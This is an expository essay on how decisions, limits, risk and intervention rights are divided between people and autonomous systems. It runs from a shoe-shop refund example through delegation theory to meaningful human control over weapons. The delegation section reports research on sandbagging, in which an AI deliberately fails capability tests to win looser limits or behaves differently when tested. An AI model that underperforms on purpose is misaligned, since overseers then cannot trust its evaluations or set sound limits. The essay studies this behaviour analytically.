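# Dividing Decisions Between People and Autonomous Systems: Who Sets the Bounds, Who Accepts the Risk and Who May Intervene

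## What people and an autonomous system divide between them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Organisations use such systems to trade shares, drive cars, adjust insulin doses and edit software, while people keep some decisions and leave others to the system. Engineers first studied this division of work in process plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles. Much recent writing concerns AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

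Suppose an online shoe shop lets a program read customers' complaints, look up their orders and refund claims of 100 dollars or less, while a clerk handles larger claims. This design is common, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds, order cancellations and payments among the actions that should bring in a person. To set up the program, the shop has to allocate bounds, risk tolerance and intervention rights.

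The bounds are the limits that someone fixes in advance on what the system may do, where, for how long and with what resources. Here they include the 100-dollar limit and might also include a ceiling of 20,000 dollars a day and a rule that money returns only to the card used for the payment. A program that could raise its own limit would in effect have none, so *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) excludes the agent as the source of its own bounds while it runs: "The agent operates within the policy; it does not author it." *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that the system act when a case is inside the bounds, ask when it is at the boundary, and either abstain or escalate when it is outside. Escalating means handing a decision to a person because the case meets a preset condition.

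Risk tolerance is how much expected harm or loss the responsible party will accept in return for the benefit. If the program pays 10,000 refunds a month, averaging 40 dollars, and 2 per cent of them are mistakes, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.02 × 40, or 8,000 dollars a month. Clerks who spent five minutes on each claim at 24 dollars an hour would cost 20,000 dollars a month. Somebody still has to judge whether the saving justifies the loss, because the 100-dollar limit only caps the loss on one claim. The monthly loss also depends on the error rate and the volume, which can change while the limit stays the same. Some of the harm also falls outside the shop's accounts, on customers whose valid claims the program rejects and who never agreed to bear that risk.

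An intervention right is the authority to approve, veto, correct or stop an action. The clerk has this right over claims above 100 dollars. A supervisor might have the right to switch the program off, and a third person might have the right to override it, which means replacing its decision with a different one.

In a one-person business the owner has all of these responsibilities. In a larger one the head of customer service may choose the limit, the finance director may answer for the 8,000 dollars, and a night supervisor may have the off switch without ever having seen the calculation. Responsibilities can also be split between firms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building ways for an agent to pause and ask for human input, and leaves the choice of oversight to the deployer, the organisation that puts the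 system to use. These splits can work as long as somebody records them. OpenAI advises human oversight of high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but that condition does not settle whose confidence counts. In the shoe shop the head of service and the finance director could easily disagree about that.

A right to intervene also differs from an intervention duty, the obligation to use that right. The night supervisor may be free to stop the program but have no instruction to look at it. Neither the right nor the duty gives the supervisor the practical ability to intervene. During a rush of 120 refunds an hour, a supervisor who checked each one would have thirty seconds per refund and would need the delivery records on screen and a way to recover money already sent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI systems that write, defend and test software,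 states that an operator who cannot meet the conditions of the role "is not oversight and should not be counted as such".

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for the human position is "the loop". With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until the person approves. With a person on the loop, the system acts while the person watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, the system acts and they learn of it afterwards or not at all. In the shoe shop, the clerk is in the loop for a 250-dollar claim. For a 60-dollar claim, the supervisor is on the loop if watching payments as they go out, and out of the loop if the only check is a monthly report.

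*Builder, Defender, Breaker* draws the important boundary between having a person in the loop and having one on the loop. In the loop, a person approves every action. On the loop, a person authorises a range of reversible actions with limited consequences in advance, then supervises and audits a sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs. Approving every decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and at high volume it turns into rubber-stamping. Monitoring saves time but relies on vigilance, which fades. The same work adds a position "over" the loop, in which people set objectives and review overall performance. This works at any volume, but people notice harm to individuals late. It recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people.

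As agents carry out longer chains of actions, it becomes impossible for people to approve each one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The paper therefore proposes checkpoints matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and looser approval rules for agents that have shown themselves reliable.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on military AI by a United States Army lawyer, sharply criticizes this vocabulary. The terms date from at least 1965, when a report for NASA sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli objects that the label depends on where one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because the driver steers and switches the system on and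 off. If the process is only managing speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. DiNapoli adds that the label sets no minimum for what the person must contribute and draws attention away from choices that people made earlier. For weapons, DiNapoli would replace it with meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands it.

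In practice, it is easy to answer the cruise-control objection by naming the action the label applies to, as in "in the loop for refunds above 100 dollars." The point about earlier choices is harder to answer, because that phrase omits the person who chose the 100-dollar threshold.

### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, gave a finer scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Later authors usually condense the levels roughly as follows.

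| Level | What the computer does | In the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk reads, decides and pays |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists refund, exchange, credit and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists refund and exchange |
| 4 | Suggests one | The program recommends a refund |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It pays when the clerk agrees |
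| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It pays after ten minutes unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and notifies the clerk |
| 8 | Acts and informs the person only if asked | It pays, and the clerk can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts and informs the person only if it decides to | It pays and reports the claims it selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It pays or refuses, and the clerk has no part |

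Level 5 is the clearest case of a person in the loop, and level 6 is the clearest case of a person on the loop. Level 7 is harder to classify because the clerk who receives a notice can stop the next payment but can only try to recover the last one.

Sheridan explained much later, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were meant to counter the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it; the reply was that it was never meant to in the original report.

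In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They reasoned that a system can automate each function to a different degree.

For a 250-dollar claim, the shoe shop's program gathers and analyses the information on its own. It retrieves the order, the courier's record and the customer's photographs, then compares the claim with the returns policy and estimates the chance of fraud. It recommends a decision to the clerk, who makes the choice. Once the clerk agrees, the program sends the money. A single rating of "level 5" would not show how much the clerk depends on the program's gathering and analysis. If the program failed to retrieve a courier's note that the returned box was empty, the clerk would approve a bad claim in good faith, despite having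 full authority to refuse it. For a 60-dollar claim, the ratings for gathering and analysis stay the same, but the rating for choosing is much higher.

### The person who is left to watch

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even with the right facts on the screen. This tendency is called automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, so expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research in which people agreed more readily with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. It also describes approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. A clerk who has agreed with two hundred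 sound recommendations is less likely to notice a wrong one.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of a deeper difficulty, which concerns skill. It discusses process plants, where a computer ran normal operation and an operator took over when something went wrong. Designers automate because people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which are often the hard ones.

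Operators also lose manual skill when they don't use it, according to the same argument, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades unless the operator uses it and sees the results. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks a current picture of it; operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to build one. Operators usually have to take over when something has already failed, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

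Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing them. If a computer is used because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may therefore need the largest investment in training the people who stand by.

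This argument drew on earlier studies and industrial experience, and it applies more strongly to some processes than to others. Bainbridge notes that a system can shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, which is impossible for an aircraft in flight. The shoe shop can stop paying refunds for an afternoon and only annoy some customers. Frequent problems also keep operators in practice. For other processes, Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator.

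Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, which take intermediate steps faster than a person can review them. They call the evidence for agents "emerging", and some of it consists of users' own accounts, so the case is less settled than for aircraft and plants. But if they are right, the advice to relax approval as an agent proves itself has a problem. Suppose the program does well and the shop raises its limit from 100 to 500 dollars. The clerks now see only a handful of claims a week, all of them large or strange. Clerks who once handled every claim still know what a doctored photograph looks like, but new recruits have had little chance to learn. The record that justified the higher limit covers only the program's performance, not the clerks'.

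### What a single scale leaves out

Suppose two shops both run refund software at level 7 with a limit of 100 dollars. In the first, the finance director chose the limit after estimating the losses and agreed to take responsibility for them. In the second, the limit was the vendor's default, and nobody at the shop has ever considered it. Both shops get the same rating because the scale describes only how "the human" and "the computer" share a task once somebody has decided on the terms. It does not record who decided on those terms or who bears the loss if they turn out badly.

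Newer scales keep this feature even when they improve on the old one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They describe how, at each level, an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle a request for help in understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the work, and consults the user for preferences and direction. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. That makes the missing information more important, since somebody has to make that decision.

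Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, make a related distinction between authority, which is what an agent may decide, and autonomy, which is how independently it decides. The shoe-shop program has great autonomy and little authority. A program that could propose a new returns policy, but had to consult a manager at every step, would have the reverse. They also tested a numerical autonomy score in a simulated supply chain, where each firm orders stock from the next, and found that it was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped the firms nearer the source of supply and hurt those nearer the customer.

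An organisation has to write down separately what the scales omit. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that it specify what it delegates, under what graduated authority, with what oversight, and how control returns to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, along with authority and clear roles. The shoe shop would need perhaps a page to record who set the 100-dollar limit and who may change it, who accepted an expected loss of 8,000 dollars a month, and who must check the payments, how often, and with what power to stop them. How large the limit should be and when the shop should take back control are questions for formal models of delegation.

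## Theories of delegation: how much freedom to give and when to take it back

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how wide such limits should be. In the delegation problem, a principal has the power to decide, and an agent knows more about the case but wants a somewhat different outcome. The principal cannot use payments to change what the agent wants and can only choose which decisions to permit. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply this problem to AI agents and allow that a system's preferences may be only shorthand for a consistent pattern in its choices.

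### Where to put the cap

Suppose the shoe shop also lets its program settle claims on damaged shoes that cost 100 dollars a pair. The right refund may be anything from zero to 100 dollars, and the program can work it out from the customer's photographs, which nobody at the shop has time to study. But the vendor tuned the program on satisfaction scores, so without limits it overpays every customer by ten dollars. A flat refund of 50 dollars would remove this bias but ignore the photographs. Capping the refunds works better than either setting no limits or paying a flat amount.

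Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates his standard case. The principal's ideal decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent's ideal is higher by b, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal. Holmström proved that the principal should permit any decision up to a cap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) shows that the cap must be the decision the principal would choose knowing only that the agent has hit the cap. With a cap at a, the agent hits it whenever the principal's ideal is above a − b. Those ideals average (a − b + 1)/2, and setting this equal to a gives a cap of 1 − b. The shop should therefore let the program refund up to 90 dollars.

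When the ideal is below 1 − 2b, the agent overshoots by b, which adds b²(1 − 2b) to the expected loss. Above that point, the decision stays at 1 − b while the ideal ranges from b below it to b above it, which adds 2b³/3. The total is b² − 4b³/3, compared with b² under complete freedom and 1/12, or about 0.083, under a fixed decision of 1/2.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no freedom |
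|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.1, nearly all of the gain comes from delegating, and the cap reduces the remaining loss by only 13 per cent. The cap matters much more at b = 0.3, where full freedom is worse than none. At b = 0.5, the principal no longer benefits from the agent's knowledge, because even the best cap leaves a loss no smaller than that of a fixed decision.

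A plain cap isn't always the best bound. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that permitting an unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough, but that in other circumstances it is better to forbid some options in the middle. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of juries, which may settle on a lesser charge when the evidence for the serious one is unclear. Judges therefore instruct jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence, which rules out the compromise. Ball and Gao find that a gap can also help when the agent has to make an effort to learn the facts. If the shoe shop's program could skip the photographs, its best guess would be 60 dollars, the average refund plus its usual extra ten. Forbidding refunds close to 60 dollars would make guessing less attractive.

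### When nobody knows the bias

The shop knew that its program overpaid by ten dollars, but the deployer of an AI system rarely has such a figure, because the system's tendencies emerge from training and nobody writes them down in advance. Bergemann and colleagues replace the known b with a range of possible values with a mean and a variance. If no possible bias is too large, the best rule is still a single cap, at 1 minus the square root of (mean² + variance).

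Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. The mean is still 0.1, but the best cap falls from 0.9 to about 0.86 and the expected loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0154. The principal's uncertainty therefore leads to both a tighter limit and a larger loss. Variance and squared average bias have equal weight in the formula, so a developer can secure a looser cap for a system by reducing its bias or by giving the deployer a firmer idea of how large the bias is.

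Letting a system's own report of its bias determine which of several sets of limits applies fails because any system could give whichever report brought the loosest limit. A more biased system also gains more from a loose cap, while the principal wants to give it a tight one. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* recommends the same cap for every agent when the principal's losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error. When they grow less steeply, the principal gains by offering a choice between a cap and a set of permitted decisions that includes more extreme ones but excludes those in the middle.

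Tests of ability give the principal firmer evidence than a system's own report, because a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if bias falls with ability, testing lets the principal do as well as if it knew everything about the system, but if bias rises with ability, testing brings no gain over one common cap. To illustrate the second case, suppose a weaker system can take decisions only up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.05, while a stronger one can reach 1 and has a bias of 0.3. The principal would like to let the weaker system use its full range and cap the stronger one at 0.7, but the stronger system could fail the test on purpose and get a cap of 0.8. Bergemann and colleagues call this sandbagging and cite experiments in which models scored lower after learning that a high score would bring restrictions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and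 OpenAI all have policies that attach stricter safety requirements to models with more dangerous abilities. If a lower score brings wider access under such policies, an able system has a reason to hide what it can do.

In *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the principal also does not know how often each kind of case comes up, and judges a rule by its worst case. With fixed limits, the best rule gives the agent full freedom if the bias b is at most 0.5 and none if it is larger. The principal can do better by randomising. The best rule always permits one low default decision, always forbids the range just above it, and then permits an interval whose floor and ceiling are drawn at random. The gap stops the agent from choosing something slightly higher when the default is about right. At b = 0.5 this rule cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17, and it remains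 best when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias. At b = 0.1, however, the paper's formula gives almost no improvement. Random limits would also mean different refunds for identical shoes, which a shop would find hard to explain to customers.

All these models compare decisions on a fixed set of cases. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a more capable agent encounters different cases. A somewhat misaligned agent may be worth using if it finds better opportunities than the principal would alone, and a well-aligned agent may not be worth using if it ends up in worse situations. The shop's refund program can do little to change which cases it encounters, but an agent that looks for new suppliers can do a lot.

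### The right to decide and the power to decide

A cap sets what an agent may do without asking. A person signs off on everything else, but may still have little control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects are good. The principal learns this with probability E and the agent with probability e, and both can raise their chances with effort. The principal picks her own favourite if she has the facts and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal, because an unexamined alternative could be much worse. The agent's judgement therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e, although the principal could overrule every proposal. Suppose a clerk has time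 to investigate one claim in five, and a program reaches a recommendation on 95 per cent of all claims. The program then has real authority over 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, of the claims that the clerk signs.

On this account, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance. A clerk who overruled the program without looking at the evidence would usually make things worse, so telling the clerk to be more critical achieves little unless the clerk also gets time and information. Rubber-stamping does more harm when the two sides' interests differ more. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. They observe that company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it because they lack time.

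They argue that a principal may also give up the formal right to decide in order to encourage initiative. An employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for information, so a manager may gain by promising not to interfere, even though some decisions will then suit the employee better than the manager. This reason is weaker for handing formal authority to software, because a program does not reduce its effort after being overruled.

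The effect on the person may matter more. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans study it in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where a principal gives a decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choice may be closer to what the principal wants, but a person who expects the AI to decide has less reason to learn about the options. Athey, Bryan and Gans find that a principal who needs that effort is more likely to leave authority with the person, and may even invest less in the AI's reliability or adopt an AI that may be biased. Improving the AI can therefore conflict with keeping the person informed.

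### When a review is worth its cost

Time for investigation is scarce, so somebody has to choose which decisions deserve it. Suppose an action is wrong with probability p and an error costs L. A review costs c, and the reviewer catches a share k of the errors. Without a review the expected loss is pL. With one it is c + p(1 − k)L, because some errors get through. The review pays for itself when pL is larger than c + p(1 − k)L, which simplifies to:

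p > c/(kL)

If an error costs 10,000 dollars, a review costs 20 dollars and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors, the organisation should review any action with an error probability above 0.22 per cent. If the reviewer catches only 14 per cent, the threshold rises to 1.4 per cent. Fewer actions are worth reviewing when the reviewer catches fewer errors, so adding reviews is a poor way to make up for weak ones. The later discussion of coding agents covers measured catch rates.

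The same formula applies to the shoe shop's limit. Five minutes of a clerk's time costs two dollars, and 2 per cent of the program's refunds are mistakes. If a mistake loses the whole claim and the clerk catches 90 per cent of mistakes, review saves more than it costs on claims above 2/(0.9 × 0.02), or 111 dollars, so the limit of 100 dollars is about right. If the clerk catches 14 per cent, the limit should be 714 dollars. Both figures depend on mistakes being as common in large claims as in small ones. If large claims attract more fraud, the limit should be lower.

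The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 gave the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates the rule for a yes-or-no question. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the classifier should answer only when one answer has a probability above 0.8. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the rule to agents built on language models, which should escalate when their probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the labour cost to the error cost. Both thresholds match the formula above when k = 1, meaning that the reviewer misses nothing.

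*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an imperfect reviewer differently. A junior AI agent can hand its task to a senior, who gets it right with probability q. At the last step, the junior should escalate when its confidence is below q minus the ratio of the escalation fee to L. At earlier steps the confidence threshold is higher, because escalating also saves the cost of the junior's remaining work. For the 10,000-dollar error, a 20-dollar fee and q = 0.95, the junior should escalate at the last step only if its chance of being wrong is above 5.2 per cent. This error threshold is more than twenty times the one for the reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors, because the senior starts afresh and may replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas under the formula with k a reviewer never spoils a sound action. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its reviewers correct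 the machine's work or redo it.

A single q or k also hides that people are better at some cases than at others. Learning to defer is a family of methods that addresses this by training a system on past cases for which both the experts' answers and the correct ones are known. The system learns to hand over cases where the expert is likely to be right and the machine wrong. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) describes Chow's approach as the special case in which every deferral has the same fixed cost, and notes a weakness of that approach, which is that the cases that confuse the machine may confuse the expert too. If a blurred photograph of a mole is as hard for the dermatologist to judge as for the software, sending it over costs money without improving the diagnosis.

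### Envelopes and the return of control

The threshold falls as L rises, so a system should need more confidence before it takes a more damaging action. *Toward a Science of Intent* builds this into what it calls a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. An action is inside the envelope if the system is confident enough, given the action's severity, that four conditions all hold: it has understood the task, its evidence is admissible, its method is permitted, and it has the authority to act.

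The worked example is a request to rebook a business trip. The agent may hold a seat and draft a message to the traveller on its own if the flight is domestic, is in the same cabin and adds no more than 200 dollars to the fare, and if the airline data is less than fifteen minutes old. International trips and visa risks go to a person. Confidence that the agent has authority to act differs from the error probability in the review formula, because a system can find the cheapest suitable flight and still have no authority to book it.

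Envelopes must also cover sequences of actions. An organisation may let an employee draft payments and approve them, but not do both for the same payment. The shoe shop would need a similar rule to stop its program from splitting a 300-dollar refund into three of 100. The proposal is a conceptual framework with no experiments to support it, and the main practical difficulty would be producing any estimate of the four-part confidence.

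An envelope checks each action or planned sequence separately, regardless of whether the last hour went badly. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an AI agent's mistakes can lead to more mistakes, because an erroneous result becomes part of the information the agent uses next. One coding agent in the paper's data tried to read a script from the wrong location, and later reported that a setup step was missing although the step was in the file it had inspected.

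They describe such runs with a Hawkes process, a statistical model also used for earthquake aftershocks. Incidents have a base rate, and each one raises the rate of further incidents by an amount that fades with time. A supervisor chooses between directing the work with AI help and letting the AI run alone, and while in charge also chooses how much effort to put into checking. Checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another. The supervisor weighs the quality of the project against labour, instability and handovers. After a cluster of incidents, the supervisor can do better by taking over, continuing to check even when the work looks sound again, and handing back control after a quiet period.

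The evidence for clustering comes from two data sets. For the first, Yan and colleagues labelled errors in 163 sessions of coding agents from five software projects and tested their predictions on 78 of them, which contained 52 incidents. The second covered 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting goals, with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. In both, a model that used the history of incidents predicted new ones better than a matched model without it, and the 90 per cent intervals for the gain excluded zero. The analysis was exploratory. The labels were provisional, the researchers had tried other specifications before they settled on the larger test set, and the second data set had no clock times. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error caused the next, since a difficult task could produce both.

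Yan and colleagues trained and tested the take-back rule in a simulation, where they specified how errors spread and how well checking works. No real supervisor has tried it. On their combined score, where higher is better, the learned rule reached −93.6 when the AI started in control, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the person started in control, it reached −94.7, against −96.0 for permanent human control. The best arrangement depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person held control 0.9 per cent of the time if incidents triggered others at half the standard strength, and 73.6 per cent of the time at one and a half times the standard strength. A larger penalty for each handover tended to keep control with whichever side had it at the start.

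The rule also does not guarantee an immediate handover in an emergency, because the supervisor sets how urgently a handover should happen and it then comes after a random delay. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens, and note that critical incidents may need a separate, immediate override.

### Costs, error estimates and reviewers

The review formula depends on a judgement, because someone has to choose L. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of reviews by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay, and the cost of errors from the revenue the business would lose when dissatisfied customers left. That revenue figure leaves out most of the harm to people who see a threatening post or have a harmless one removed. Whoever chooses L sets the organisation's risk tolerance, even if the number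 is stored in a configuration file that only engineers read.

Some methods do not require anyone to state what an error costs. Punzi and colleagues describe one that fixes the share of cases the machine must handle and then minimises errors among them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits how often the classifier may decline. Such limits suit an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers, but they still imply a cost per error. Suppose a review costs 20 dollars, reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors, and the least risky action they review has a 1 per cent chance of error. The organisation is then behaving as if an error cost 20/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 2,200 dollars, and it should check whether that figure is right.

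The error probability is even harder to obtain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls the exact probabilities that Chow's rule requires "impossible in practice", and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports earlier findings that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Suppose a system estimates its chance of error at 0.1 per cent when the true figure is 1 per cent. In the 10,000-dollar example, it skips the review and the expected loss is 100 dollars, whereas a review would have reduced the total to 30 dollars. Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below 0.22 per cent, an organisation would need about 1,350 consecutive actions without an error, all similar to the actions it wants to stop reviewing.

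A system may also estimate its chance of error correctly and still escalate at the wrong point. *Act or Escalate?* sets out a test that separates this fault from a poor estimate. Researchers first give the model no signal about its accuracy, so that its rate of escalation reflects its own estimate. They then signal different levels of accuracy and find the one at which it escalates half the time. When an error costs 500 times as much as a review, that level should be 99.8 per cent. But Bergemann and colleagues show why a system might behave differently under test than in use if the result decides how much freedom it gets.

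The reviewer's catch rate also changes. Punzi and colleagues describe a pilot study in which legal experts working with a faulty system accepted recommendations based on irrelevant or random factors. Reviewers can also reject sound output after seeing the machine fail. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described in operators reinforces itself in the formula. As reviewers get out of practice, k falls and the threshold rises, so the organisation sends them fewer cases, which seems reasonable each time but leaves them with even less practice.

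An organisation can break this cycle by sending reviewers some actions that the threshold would let through. At 20 dollars each, a hundred extra reviews a month cost 2,000 dollars, and no single review has to catch an error to justify its cost. If the organisation plants a few known mistakes among them, it can also estimate k.

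## Autonomous weapons and the idea of meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. For decades navies have used guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would react too slowly. Newer weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, can use the same ability for attack. The review formula is of little use here because armies rarely have a thousand comparable engagements from which to estimate an error rate, and an error may kill people who had no say in how much risk was acceptable. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have therefore argued mostly about what kind of control people must keep.

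### From a campaign phrase to two conditions

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against the harm weapons do, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, in papers urging the British government to rule out weapons that could attack without it. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning in a 2016 briefing for the organisation, starting from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, does not have real control, and the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such cases.

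Moyes also listed the requirements for such control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user must have accurate information about the objective, the weapon and the surroundings, and enough time to judge and intervene. Somebody must be accountable for the result.

Diplomats can ask for the elements on that list, but it doesn't explain why they together amount to control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered an explanation in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people control an action when it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child controls the car in this sense even when the road is empty.

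Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the theory into two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander has reason to spare ambulances, the weapon's behaviour has to change when an ambulance appears. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what its effects may be, and recognises that others may rightly hold that person responsible.

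An anti-personnel mine can meet the tracing condition and fail the tracking one. The officer who lays it knows how it works, can foresee that it will explode under whoever treads on it, and accepts responsibility for putting it there. But it explodes the same way under an advancing soldier, a soldier coming to surrender and a child, although the officer has strong reasons to treat them differently. A sophisticated weapon can meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing one. Suppose a drone reliably holds its fire whenever the rules of engagement require it to. The commander who launches it wrongly believes that it attacks only targets an operator has marked, and its engineers never learned where the army would use it. The drone responds to the right reasons, but nobody involved in designing or using it understands what it may do there.

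Neither condition depends on a person being in or on the loop. Someone who approves every strike may still lack control, and a weapon that nobody watches could in principle be under control if it responds to the right reasons and a responsible person understands it. Many campaigners would reject that last possibility because they want a person to make the decision to kill, however well the machine behaves.

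The account also leaves open whose reasons count when people disagree. A gunner may want to fire to protect the unit, while the commander's plan requires waiting and the law protects someone both would attack. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, writing about cars in 2020, arranged reasons by how closely they bear on an action, from the operator's immediate intention through longer-term plans to the norms of society. Their scale helps a designer see which reasons a system responds to, but it does not settle which should prevail.

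### Whether anyone can apply the phrase

The most common complaint is that nobody can tell whether a given weapon meets the standard. In the UN talks, the United States has objected to the word "control" as well as "meaningful". Its delegation argued in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation, and that the important thing is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. For example, a guided missile that corrects its own course gives the person who fired it less control but is more likely to hit the intended target.

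A strict reading would also rule out weapons that few people object to. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates twenty kilometres away cannot call the shell back or see who is there when it lands. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a standard closer to existing practice. It requires that people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that the weapon has been tested and its users trained. The artillery crew may have meaningful control by this standard if someone has established what is at the coordinates.

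Some vagueness in the phrase "meaningful human control" has helped to start negotiations. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that states could support the phrase because each could interpret it in its own way. She proposed that existing humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, should set a minimum for any interpretation. But a vague phrase is less useful to an officer who must decide whether a mission complies with it.

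Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini try to close this gap in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They give the human three functions: to stop a malfunction from turning into a disaster, to be accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. They doubt that one level of control can serve all three functions for every weapon. By default, a person would choose the targets, and states would have to agree on any exceptions beforehand. Rules would set the required level of control according to the mission, the place and the kind of target. A few moments to veto an attack might be enough for a fixed battery that shoots down incoming rockets, but far too little for a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town.

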